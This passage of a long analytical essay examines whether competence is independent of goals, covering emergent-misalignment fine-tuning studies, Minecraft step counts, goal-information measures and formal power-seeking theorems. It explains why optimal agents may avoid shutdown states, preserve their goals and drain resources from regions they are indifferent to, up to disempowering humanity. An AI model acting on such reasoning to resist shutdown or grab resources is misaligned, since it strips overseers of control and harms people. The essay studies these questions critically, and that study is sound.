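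The experiments provide less evidence about strong orthogonality, because a chatbot that solves a maths problem at a user's request is more like a person who makes paperclips for pay than an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. To test the thesis, researchers would have to change what a model pursues and measure its competence before and after.

Experiments on *emergent misalignment* come close to making such a change. Researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of examples, and it starts giving harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on data about medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts about other subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time.

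These figures measure how often the models' answers were misaligned, not how well a model pursues a new goal. Most of the answers were not misaligned, and a model can give bad advice without trying to achieve anything. As with the maths updates, fine-tuning may also draw on something already in the model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

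These experiments can also mislead if fine-tuning damages a model's competence, since the model may then give strange answers that look malicious. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that common evaluations can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of capability. Their benchmark therefore tracks capability and coherence separately, and compares each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data. Using it on eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment can behave very differently.

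A test of strong orthogonality would need a similar comparison. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model to pursue an unusual goal without being asked, and give another copy the same amount of training in following instructions. They could then instruct the second copy to pursue the same goal, and give both copies the same time and computing power. If the first copy did consistently worse across different training methods, that would be evidence against strong orthogonality. If the copies did equally well, that would support the thesis for that goal.

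## How much of the work toward one goal also serves others?

Omohundro and Bostrom presented convergent subgoals largely as a warning about how advanced machines might behave, but tailcalled uses them to explain how one mind can be good at many things. If earning money is a step in solving thousands of different problems, an agent that learns to do it has partly solved all of them.

According to the no-free-lunch theorems, every problem-solving method does equally well when its results are averaged over all possible tasks. For example, a test with three true-or-false questions has eight possible answer keys, and any set of answers gets an average of 1.5 questions right across the eight. Learning the first two answers doesn't help with the third, which is "true" in one of the two remaining keys and "false" in the other. Even arithmetic is useless on average, because for every test that awards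 a point for a correct sum, another could take a point away.

In the real world, adding correctly is useful far more often than adding wrongly. tailcalled concludes that general intelligence depends on such overlaps between real tasks. If every goal needed its own algorithm, nobody could be good at solving problems in general.

The common subtasks include mental operations as well as practical steps. For example, many computations involve multiplying large tables of numbers. No real agent can check every possible plan, so it has to break its problems into smaller ones. According to tailcalled, the methods for solving these smaller problems rely on many details of how the world works, so general intelligence may be a large collection of tricks with no simple core. That would support the argument for goal-independent competence, because much of the work of building such a collection would be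 shared across goals.

Erik Jenner, a commenter, added that a task requires only a limited amount of any common means. An AI that is building nanotechnology needs computing power and equipment for experiments. Killing everyone who might interfere would also raise its chance of success, but it isn't necessary for building the nanotechnology. Knowing that a subgoal is common therefore doesn't tell us how far an agent will pursue it. Theorems about power-seeking are attempts to answer that question.

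### Factoring integers and playing Go

Another commenter, Logan Zoellner, attributed general intelligence to simplicity rather than shared subtasks. On this view, our universe has simple patterns, so an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well even at unrelated tasks. Zoellner's example was a program that has to factor large integers and also play the board game Go. These tasks share no subgoals, and a program on an abstract computer has no resources to acquire. Yet Zoellner expected a program that prefers simplicity, such as the theoretical agent AIXI, to do better than one that samples every possible algorithm and keeps the best.

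tailcalled replied that Go has many common subtasks of its own. Every game starts on the same empty board, and patterns such as ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board, recur in many positions. None of this helps with factoring. If shared subtasks explain competence, programs that play Go should therefore have little in common with programs that factor integers, and this seems to be true. The main thing they share is a need for computing power. tailcalled also thought that AIXI would do worse than a program that checks which task it has been given and then runs a specialised algorithm.

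This is a good answer about the finished programs, but somebody has to discover the two specialised algorithms first, and a preference for simple patterns could help them find both. tailcalled could respond that looking for simple patterns is itself a common subtask, since the original post counts discovering generally useful tricks as one. That would make the two explanations nearly the same, but "subtask" would then cover almost anything that helps with more than one problem.

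The example counts against the claim that efficiency varies little between goals, whichever explanation is right. The work that makes a program brilliant at Go barely helps it factor numbers. But neither task is a goal in the physical world. An agent that had to win a Go tournament or break a bank's encryption would also need hardware, electricity and money, and these would be much the same for both.

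### Heuristics and stored solutions

An agent may be able to plan for two goals in the same way even if they have no steps in common. According to johnswentworth, this is because planning shortcuts, or heuristics, depend mostly on the environment. The woman who planned her grocery trip by choosing a time first could use the same rule to plan a meeting, a workout or a holiday, although the rule would be less useful to someone with plenty of free time.

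Another of his examples is a road map. One way to find a heuristic is to *relax* a problem by ignoring most of its constraints. A driver who could ignore mountains and the layout of the roads would travel in a straight line. For each possible stop, A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes, adds the distance already covered to the straight-line distance remaining. It explores the stop with the lowest total first. For a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, the total is about 1,000 miles for Sacramento and 1,500 for Phoenix, so the algorithm explores Sacramento first. The same heuristic applies if the driver is going to Denver instead, but the totals are then about 1,300 for Sacramento and 950 for Phoenix, so the algorithm explores Phoenix first.

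johnswentworth gives two reasons to expect this. One is that an environment imposes many of the same constraints on every goal. Everyone has to obey the laws of physics, and most people have limited time and money. He adds that the same few constraints will very often be the ones that hold an agent back, but he derives this from instrumental convergence. It therefore can't serve as independent evidence that different goals call for the same means.

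The other reason is that distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the rest. The weather over each wheat field, for example, affects a baker mainly through the price and quality of her flour. Knowing how to buy good flour cheaply helps her whether she wants to get rich or feed the poor. But this reason doesn't apply to goals that depend on the lost details, such as controlling the hash of the universe's state.

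Choosing a time first and using straight-line distance each help with a set of fairly similar goals. johnswentworth notes that straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate, and Leon Lang, summarising his post in a comment, limited the claim to similar types of goals. An agent with a new type of goal may need new heuristics, but it can still look for them by relaxing the problem. The method of finding heuristics may therefore be more general than the heuristics.

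An agent can also store its solutions to subproblems that keep coming up. Suppose a driver takes an hour to work out a good route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and ten minutes each to plan routes from Sacramento to six other cities. Planning all six trips from Los Angeles from scratch would take seven hours, but if she remembers the route to Sacramento, it takes two.

johnswentworth doesn't count stored solutions as heuristics, because they mostly speed up a search without steering it. Lucius Bushnaq objected in the comments that both replace a difficult problem with an easier one. A relaxed problem is easier because it has fewer constraints, and a stored one because the agent already knows the answer. In either case, the route to Sacramento is a habit with a goal built in, like driving to the grocery shop every Thursday. But this habit survives a change of final goal, as long as the way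 to the new goal still leads through Sacramento.

### Counting steps in Minecraft

In the video game Minecraft, fixed recipes determine what a player needs, which makes it possible to count the steps that different goals share. The game has no single objective. According to *MineRL* (2019), which presents a large dataset of recorded games, a large number of the objectives that players choose require them to collect a strict set of items first. *Optimus-1* (2024) describes how this works for iron tools. Wooden tools can mine stone, stone tools can mine iron ore, and a furnace turns the ore into ingots. A player who starts with nothing has to:

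1. collect logs
2. cut them into planks
3. make sticks
4. make a crafting table from four planks
5. make a wooden pickaxe
6. mine cobblestone
7. make a stone pickaxe
8. make a furnace from eight cobblestones
9. mine iron ore
10. smelt the ore into ingots, with spare wood as fuel

In an eleventh step, she can turn the ingots into an iron pickaxe, a bucket or shears. The pickaxe takes three ingots and two sticks, according to Fandom's *Iron Pickaxe*, while the bucket takes three ingots and the shears take two. The three goals therefore share ten steps and differ only in the last. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (2023), which introduced an AI agent for Minecraft, also lists 11 required skills for each of the three.

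To reach a fourth goal, taming a wolf, the player has to kill skeletons for their bones, find a wolf and feed it the bones. None of these steps is on the list, so all four goals have no step in common. A cautious player might make a wooden sword before fighting the skeletons. She would then need eight steps, four of which (logs, planks, sticks and the crafting table) would also serve the iron goals.

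In the formula C(*g*) = S + s(*g*), adding the wolf reduces S, the number of shared steps, from ten to zero or four, although the bucket is no harder to make than before. S includes only the steps that all the goals share, so it leaves out the ten that three of the four goals still have in common.

The result also depends on what we count as a step and what the agent starts with. For mining a diamond, *Odyssey* (2024) counts 13 nested skills, while *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) counts ten milestones. In one task from the 2026 paper, the agent has to make an iron shield but already has a stone pickaxe, cobblestone, a crafting table and logs. The table shows how such choices affect the count for the bucket.

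| How we count | Steps to a bucket | Steps shared with pickaxe and shears | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting with nothing | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Starting with the items from the shield task | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Treating everything up to the ingots as one step | 2 | 1 | 50% |

If we counted key presses, nearly all the work would be shared, even with the wolf goal, because a player uses the same few keys to walk, look around and hit things. We could also weight each step by how long it takes. In the expert games that *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (2026) analyses, players spent far more time on some skills than on others, and mining wood was one of the main ones. Weighting by time would therefore make collecting wood, which all three iron goals require, count for more.

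Two goals can share a skill without sharing its product. A player who has learned to mine iron can use that skill for all three iron goals, but an ingot used for a bucket can't also go into shears. *Skill Reinforcement Learning and Planning for Open-World Long-Horizon Tasks* (2023) therefore distinguishes what a skill consumes from what it only requires. Making a stone pickaxe, for example, consumes three cobblestones and two sticks but only requires a crafting table nearby. If a player has already made an iron pickaxe and kept her tools and furnace, she can make a bucket by repeating only the last three steps. Outside the game, how much work carries over to another goal also depends on how easily an agent can exchange one resource for another.

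We can't generalize the figure of ten steps out of eleven to the real world, because Minecraft's designers chose to make tools depend on one another. But the example shows that the shared fraction depends on how we count the steps as well as on which goals we compare.

### How much an action depends on the goal

Information theory offers a measure that doesn't rely on a list of steps. If you can see an agent's situation but not its goal, the measure is how much you would learn about the goal, on average, from the agent's next action. You would learn nothing if the agent would do the same thing whatever its goal.

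Researchers write this quantity as I(*A*; *G* | *S*), where *A* is the action, *G* is the goal and *S* is the state, not the shared cost. In a particular state *s*, it is

I(*A*; *G* | *s*) = Σ *p*(*g* | *s*) × *π*(*a* | *s*, *g*) × log₂[ *π*(*a* | *s*, *g*) / *π*₀(*a* | *s*) ]

The sum runs over all goals *g* and actions *a*. The first factor is the probability that an agent in state *s* has goal *g*, and *π*(*a* | *s*, *g*) is the probability that it then takes action *a*. *π*₀(*a* | *s*) is the average of *π*(*a* | *s*, *g*) over the possible goals. I(*A*; *G* | *S*) is the average of this sum over all states, in bits.

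For example, suppose a corridor leads to a junction with four exits, and an agent is equally likely to want each exit. In the corridor, it walks forward whatever its goal, so *π* and *π*₀ are both 1, and the action carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits of information about the goal. At the junction, the agent always takes the exit it wants, so *π* is 1 for that exit. But *π*₀ is 1/4, so the action carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the agent takes nine steps in the corridor and one at the junction, the average is 0.2 bits per step.

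We can do the same calculation for Minecraft. If a player is equally likely to want a pickaxe, a bucket or shears, her first ten steps carry no information about her goal, and the eleventh carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If we add the wolf as a fourth, equally likely goal, and assume that she fights skeletons with her bare hands, her first step shows whether she wants the wolf, which provides 0.81 bits on average. Three times out of four she wants something made of iron, and her last step then provides another 1.58 bits. The total is 0.81 + 0.75 × 1.58, or 2 bits, the same as at the junction, because it always takes two bits to distinguish four equally likely goals. The cases differ in how long the agent can put off choosing between the goals, and all four goals share only the work it does before the first choice.

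van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, calculated this quantity for an agent in a simulated building with six rooms. Its goal could be any square in any room, with equal probability. They looked for policies that depended as little as possible on the goal without giving up much reward. This excludes pointless differences between goals. For instance, if a square lies to the north-east, the agent can often go either north or east first, so it may as well pick one direction and use it for all such squares.

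The agent's actions carried the most information about its goal where the paths to different doorways crossed, sometimes several squares before a doorway. Actions in the doorways often carried less than actions in the squares around them, because only two moves are useful in a doorway. The agent could achieve close to 90% of the maximum performance with only half the goal information that the best policy needed. A Minecraft player could make a similar compromise by always smelting three ingots. She could then postpone the choice between a bucket and shears until the last step, but she would waste an ingot whenever she made shears.

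A policy of this kind keeps an agent's options open. If its goal changes partway, its earlier actions are more likely to have suited the new goal too. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that such a policy also makes the agent's goal harder for an observer to guess. *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011), a follow-up, uses the places where an agent needs new information about its goal as subgoals and automatically builds a policy with several levels from them.

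### Training agents to share habits

In *InfoBot*, Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for reaching their goals and penalized them according to how much information about the goal they used. The agents therefore learned habits that suit many goals and departed from them only in what the paper calls *decision states*, such as a junction at the end of a corridor.

In one experiment, the agents had to find an object somewhere in nine connected rooms. They trained in rooms of three by three squares and then had to find objects in larger ones. The table shows how often they succeeded.

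| Agent | Rooms of 5 × 5 | Rooms of 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent that knows its goal | 56% | 36% |
| InfoBot without the penalty | 44% | 24% |
| InfoBot with the penalty | 81% | 61% |

InfoBot did worst without the penalty, so its design can't explain the improvement. Agents trained with the penalty went straight from doorway to doorway. This is a sensible way to look for any object, because they could see a whole room at once.

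Goyal and colleagues also used decision states to help new agents explore. Rewarding agents for visiting likely decision states worked 90% of the time in mazes with three rooms and 85% of the time in mazes with five. A standard method that rewards agents for going to rarely visited places succeeded 95% of the time with three rooms, but never with five. Another, which rewards agents for finding things they can't predict, fell from 95% to 54%. Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) used a related measure to find subgoals without giving their agents any goals, and reported better exploration than with earlier methods that used goals.

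These experiments suggest that an agent can transfer more of its competence to unfamiliar mazes if its training favors habits that serve many goals. But every agent's goal was always to reach a place or find an object, and habits that serve all such goals may be useless for other kinds of goals.

I(*A*; *G* | *S*) also doesn't measure how much work is specific to one goal. An action can carry zero bits because it serves every goal or because only one goal is still possible. Once the Minecraft player has set off after skeletons, her goal is already known, so her later steps carry zero bits, yet none of them would help her make a bucket. Similarly, a laboratory that chooses one of four equally likely diseases to work on makes a choice that carries only two bits, but it may then spend decades on research that doesn't help with the other three.

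## Do the theorems show that most goals call for gaining power?

Several researchers have tried to make Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal arguments rigorous by proving theorems about how often gaining power is the best move for an agent whose goal is unknown.

### The subgoals on the lists

Omohundro and Bostrom both expected almost any sufficiently intelligent agent to try to survive, keep its final goals, improve its own thinking and acquire resources. Bostrom also expected it to seek better technology. The table gives his reason for each subgoal and a case where he thought the reason might not apply.

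| Subgoal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping its final goals | In future, it will pursue its present goal only if it still has it | Partners may trust it only if it adopts keeping promises as a goal |
| Better thinking | It makes better decisions | Reliable advice may cost less than its own knowledge |
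| Better technology | It gets more of what it wants from the same inputs | Developing and learning to use the technology may cost too much |
| Resources | It can build, compute and defend more | Rivals may already own everything within reach |

Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal for which intelligence stops being worth the resources it uses. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

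Bostrom thought that an agent might want unlimited resources even if its goal was small. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use more resources to check its count again and again, because each check would make success very slightly more certain. But this follows only if the agent gives up nothing to get the resources and has no better use for them. He expected resources in space to become very easy to obtain for an agent that could build self-replicating probes and had no serious rivals. Without such technology, an agent might not find expansion worthwhile.

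### Counting the goals that favor more options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the list with a single quantity. In their sense, an agent has power if it can achieve a wide range of goals. They model the world as a Markov decision process and define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

The average runs over a distribution of reward functions *R*. For each *R*, *V*(*s*) is the total reward the best policy would collect from *s* onwards, where every step of delay multiplies a reward by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

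Suppose a woman is moving to Belgium and can take one of two trains. One goes straight to Antwerp. The other goes to Brussels, where she can change for Bruges or Ghent. She will stay for good in whichever of the three towns she reaches, so we can ignore her short stop in Brussels. We don't know her tastes, so we give each town a random rating between 0 and 1. Antwerp's rating averages 1/2, and the higher of the ratings for Bruges and Ghent averages 2/3. These averages are her power in Antwerp and in Brussels. Each town is equally likely to be her favorite, so the Brussels train is the best choice two times in three.

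The theorems don't require random ratings. They start with any fixed set of ratings and consider every way of assigning them to the outcomes. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways:

| Antwerp | Bruges | Ghent | Best train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Antwerp |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Antwerp |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Brussels |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Brussels |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Brussels |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Brussels |

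Swapping the ratings of Antwerp and Bruges turns every case in which Antwerp is best into one in which Bruges is best, so the Antwerp train can't be the better choice more often than the Brussels train. Turner and colleagues proved that this kind of symmetry has the same effect in much larger environments. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one action include a relabelled copy of the futures open after another, and the agent can reach these futures only through those two actions. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favor the action with more options as favor the other.

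When Turner and colleagues write "most reward functions", they mean most rearrangements of a given reward function, not most of the reward functions people are likely to give a machine. They acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice.

The result applies to shutdown if we treat shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If an agent could settle permanently in any of 100 states, including shutdown, and we rated the states at random, shutdown would be best only 1% of the time. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive if the agent cares about its long-run average reward, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

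The result isn't true by definition, because gaining power isn't always optimal. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, moving to a state with a power of 3/4 is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. For the other two thirds, the agent should go to a state with a power of 2/3 instead.

Power also depends on what the agent knows. Some choice of numbers would win the lottery, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win when you don't know which numbers to choose. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that counts only the policies an agent can find. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five states, and each state gets a random rating between 0 and 1. The agent's power is 1/2 if it acts blindly, 3/4 if it knows how to reach three of the states and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five. A better world model can therefore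 increase an agent's power even if nothing else changes.

These results concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

### Taking resources from places the agent does not care about

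In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2016) modelled resources directly. As the philosopher David Thorstad describes it in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), their model divides the universe into a finite number of regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each, which may yield new resources. The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found that the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain any region whose resources would bring it more utility elsewhere.

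Suppose an agent makes paperclips in one valley and doesn't care about the next valley, which has a forest. Felling the forest takes 4 units of energy and yields 10. If each unit makes 100 paperclips, the agent can make 600 more by felling the forest.

The agent would leave the forest alone if felling took more than 10 units, perhaps because people who lived there resisted. It would also have no reason to fell the trees if its factory was already running at full capacity and it had no other use for the energy. Or it might value the standing forest more than 600 paperclips. The model excludes the possibility that the forest protects the factory from floods, because each region changes only according to its own state and what the agent does there.

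Thorstad objects that results of this kind are about trade-offs between values and don't rely on convergent subgoals. This seems fair. The model shows why an indifferent agent would be dangerous to anyone living in the forest, but people who doubt the danger mostly doubt that the agent would be indifferent.

### Something can be useful and not worth pursuing

Bostrom argued that because certain things would help many agents, many agents will pursue them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference. He notes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, which is sympathetic to the thesis, makes the related point that paying $20,000 for a plane ticket to San Francisco is a better way to get there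 than doing nothing, but a bad plan if someone else sells tickets for $400.

The train example can show how much such drawbacks matter. Suppose the Brussels train might break down and leave the woman somewhere rated 0. If the train gets through with probability *q*, it is the better choice for 2*q*/3 of random ratings. This fraction is exactly half when the risk of a breakdown is 25%, and at any higher risk Antwerp is the better choice for most ratings.

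Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were sampled at random from all possible desires. If the agent has *n* options, he counts an option as convergent if the agent chooses it with a probability of more than 1/*n*. He finds only three general tendencies that meet this low standard: the agent leaves less to chance, preserves its desires and chooses actions that give it more choices later. He finds no such tendency towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

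These tendencies can be weak, as a small calculation suggests. Suppose an agent can choose between two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and we rate all four outcomes at random as before. The coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes' ratings, and an average is less likely to be very high than a single rating. The coin toss is therefore the best choice 29% of the time, compared with 35% for each certain outcome.

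More resources and more choices don't always go together. For example, a ten-year contract on an oil rig could make someone rich but leave her with fewer choices for a decade. For some goals, neither matters. Gallow points out that if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, inventing new technology would just delay the delivery.

The agent with the milk and Bostrom's agent with the 32 paperclips behave differently mainly because extra resources cost the first agent time it needs, while the second has no other use for its time. Some people therefore reply to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources at very little cost. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires. That is convincing for costs such as boredom or guilt, but less so for fuel, because an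 engine that uses half as much fuel saves it wherever the traveller is going. Bostrom's argument about space relies on savings of this kind, which make expansion attractive to more agents, though only to those with some use for what they would gain.

Even the tendency to preserve goals is controversial. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to pursue it rationally, because it no longer has that goal. But an agent that plans ahead would evaluate the change while it still had the old goal. A paperclip maximiser could foresee that losing interest in paperclips would lead to fewer of them. An agent that maximises expected utility by its present goals would normally avoid the change for that reason.

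### How far the counting can be trusted

In a later, longer critique of Turner and colleagues, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that many agents would pursue power from the claim that they would pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He writes that he often wants money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that a state can seek power without destroying its rivals.

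Power in Turner and colleagues' sense can also serve harmless aims, such as saving the whales. This doesn't count against the argument about competence, which only requires that the same means be useful for saving whales and making paperclips. But two of Thorstad's other objections concern the method of counting reward functions, so they apply to any use of the theorems.

One involves a place called Dreamland. Suppose an agent's designers replace its shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where it only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. The designers could then make the agent safe just by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad argues that if this seems absurd because one dream is much like another, we shouldn't draw conclusions about shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

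We can do the same with the trains by dividing Antwerp into 100 streets and giving each street its own random rating. The Antwerp train then becomes the best choice 98% of the time, although the town hasn't changed. Defenders of the theorem could reply that we should count only differences that goals are likely to depend on. Plausibly, money opens up futures that differ in such ways and Dreamland doesn't. But this is an assumption about what agents want, and the theorem was supposed to hold without one.

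Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were rearranged. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping his ratings of these outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

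Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose good reward functions, but they suspect it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad thinks training will probably give intelligent agents reasonable values. As an illustration, he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This suggests the model can identify the moral problem, but a chatbot's prediction about itself is weak evidence of what a much more capable agent would do. The theorem can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't model training.

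### When is one position more powerful than another?

Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis. He describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. His agents maximise expected utility, and their utility functions are drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike and excludes only agents that don't care what happens.

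If one position offers every lottery that another offers and at least one more, a randomly chosen agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also lets the agent improve on each of the other's lotteries in any direction the agent likes, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

Gallow had objected that such results are trivial if we define power as the ability to achieve one's ends at no cost, since free birthday candles are also useful in this sense. Tarsney replies that the results are simple but still informative, because they cover several of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing, so survival adds options without removing any. Free information also adds options, because the agent can ignore it. The case for resources is weaker, since it assumes that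 they help with every end.

Tarsney admits that few real choices are so clear, because most ways of gaining power also close off some possibilities. He proved that no definition of power can both rank all positions and predict what random agents will choose. Suppose a travel company raffles ten holidays and everyone who enters wins one. With a veto ticket, you can rule out one holiday, and the other nine are equally likely. With a wish ticket, you have a 25% chance of your favorite holiday and about an 8% chance of each of the others.

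| Holder of the ticket | Chance of a holiday she likes with a veto | With a wish |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every holiday but one | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one holiday | 11% | 25% |

The veto is better for someone who is easy to please and the wish is better for someone who is hard to please, so we can't say which ticket a random person is more likely to prefer without knowing how common each type is.

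Tarsney concludes that the thesis may predict little about agents that live among many others of similar strength, because seeking power there is risky and can mean giving up other things an agent wants, such as a quiet life. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. The trains illustrate why, since most random ratings would favor the Brussels train even with a 49% risk of a breakdown if it led to 99 towns instead of two.

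An agent can have power without taking it from others. Tarsney points out that if some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### The same first move, with different results

Even if most goals favored gaining power, agents might not be equally efficient at pursuing them. The theorems compare different actions for the same goal, while the claim about efficiency compares results for different goals. Suppose the woman who arrives in Brussels is certain to get a seat on the train to Bruges but has only a 1% chance of a seat on the train to Ghent. She should take the Brussels train whether she cares only about living in Bruges or only about living in Ghent, but she is 100 times as likely to succeed if her goal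 is Bruges.

Turner and colleagues' measure of power can hide such differences because it is an average over goals. If every goal has a maximum score of 1, an agent with a power of 1/2 could score 1/2 on every goal, or it could score 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. More power means a higher average score, but the claim that efficiency varies little between goals is about how widely the scores are spread.

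Skill at gaining power makes an agent about equally efficient at all goals only if the agent can convert its gains into whatever each goal requires, and the remaining work is small compared with the work of gaining power. Suppose two women each spend ten years building up the same fortune. One wants a yacht, which takes a year to build, and the other wants a cure for a disease, which takes 40 years of research. They may have made identical decisions and been equally good at business, but the first achieves her goal after 11 years and the second after 50.

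## How far can money, computing power and influence be converted into any end?

The woman who wanted a yacht and the woman who wanted a cure had equal fortunes, but one waited much longer than the other, because a fortune is only a means. In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined a man's power as "his present means, to obtain some future apparent Good", leaving open what the good is. He distinguished natural powers, such as strength and eloquence, from instrumental ones, such as riches, reputation and friends, which help a man acquire still more power. The teaching page *Hobbes on Power* reprints the chapter that makes this distinction.

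Hobbes saw that money and influence have limits as means. Riches win friends for a generous man, but they expose a miser to envy. Hobbes defined a man's worth as whatever others would give for the use of his power, so it depends on what they need. A good general is worth a lot in wartime and little in peacetime, and roughly the reverse is true of an honest judge.

The political philosopher John Rawls based a theory of justice on a similar list. His *primary goods* include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. He presumed that every rational person wants these, whatever else they want. A society could therefore identify who was badly off by comparing people's shares of primary goods, without asking about their goals.

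The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1979 that people differ in how well they can convert goods into what they value. Their needs vary with health, climate, place of work and body size. Someone who can't walk may have to pay for a wheelchair and a helper to get around a town that her neighbor crosses on foot for nothing. If the two have equal incomes and rights, Rawls's measure treats them as equally well off. Sen wanted to compare what people can do with their goods, such as moving about, feeding themselves and taking part in community life.

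Sen's two neighbors want the same thing, but a difference in goals can have the same effect as a difference in health. Rawls argued that a man who needs champagne and caviar to be as content as another is with beer and a sandwich has no claim to a larger income, because he is responsible for his own ends. Rawls may be right about fairness, but he accepts that equal incomes leave the two men unequally satisfied. The argument for goal-independent competence is about how much of its goal an agent achieves, which doesn't depend on who is responsible for the goal.

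### A conversion rate for each goal

A simple model makes Sen's point easier to apply. Let *R* be an agent's resources and *V* the amount of its goal *g* that it achieves with them:

*V* = *c*(*g*) × *R*^*α*(*g*)

Here *c*(*g*) is the goal's conversion rate, and *α*(*g*) sets how quickly returns diminish. Achieving twice as much takes twice the resources if *α* is 1, and four times the resources if *α* is 1/2. Money is the best-known case of diminishing returns. *Freer than others*, a London Review of Books review of Sen's work, points out that an extra hundred pounds means more to someone who has little than to someone who has a lot.

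Suppose two agents want as many living trees as possible, one in a rainy valley and the other in a desert. In the valley, every tree costs $2. In the desert, the agent plants first where there is groundwater, and each further tree costs more than the last. Suppose also that *R* dollars produce *V* = 0.5 × *R* living trees in the valley and *V* = 50 × √*R* in the desert.

| Wealth of each agent | Trees in the valley | Trees in the desert | Ratio |
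|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| $1 million | 500,000 | 50,000 | 10 |
| $100 million | 50 million | 500,000 | 100 |

If each agent has $1 million, the desert agent ends up with a tenth as many trees as the other. It would need $100 million to match the other's 500,000 trees. The gap grows as both agents get richer, so skill at acquiring resources can make two goals less equally achievable.

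Strong orthogonality allows for such gaps, but the claim that efficiency varies little between goals does not, unless the desert is an unusual case.

The desert agent could narrow the gap by spending part of its fortune on cheaper ways to remove salt from seawater, which would raise its conversion rate. The gap would also close if each agent wanted only 5,000 trees, since both would then succeed completely with $10,000. Wealth therefore tends to make agents with modest goals similarly successful, but it tends to widen the gap between agents with open-ended goals whose returns diminish at different speeds.

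### What money buys

Money is useful for many goals because people accept it in exchange for many things. The owner of an oil field who would rather have a factory can sell the field and buy one, without finding a factory owner who wants an oil field. But money works only while other people produce what the agent wants and are willing to sell it. Banknotes lose nearly all their value during hyperinflation, and an agent that had taken over the world and had nobody left to trade with would have no use for money.

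Money can't be converted directly into every end. The law forbids people to sell votes and verdicts, so a rich agent that wants them has to persuade somebody or commit a crime. With other things, paying gets the buyer something different. A collector can buy a Nobel medal at an auction, but that doesn't make him a laureate, and paying for someone's company doesn't by itself make them a friend. Money can still help indirectly, by paying for a laboratory or for free time to meet people, but the conversion rate is low and uncertain.

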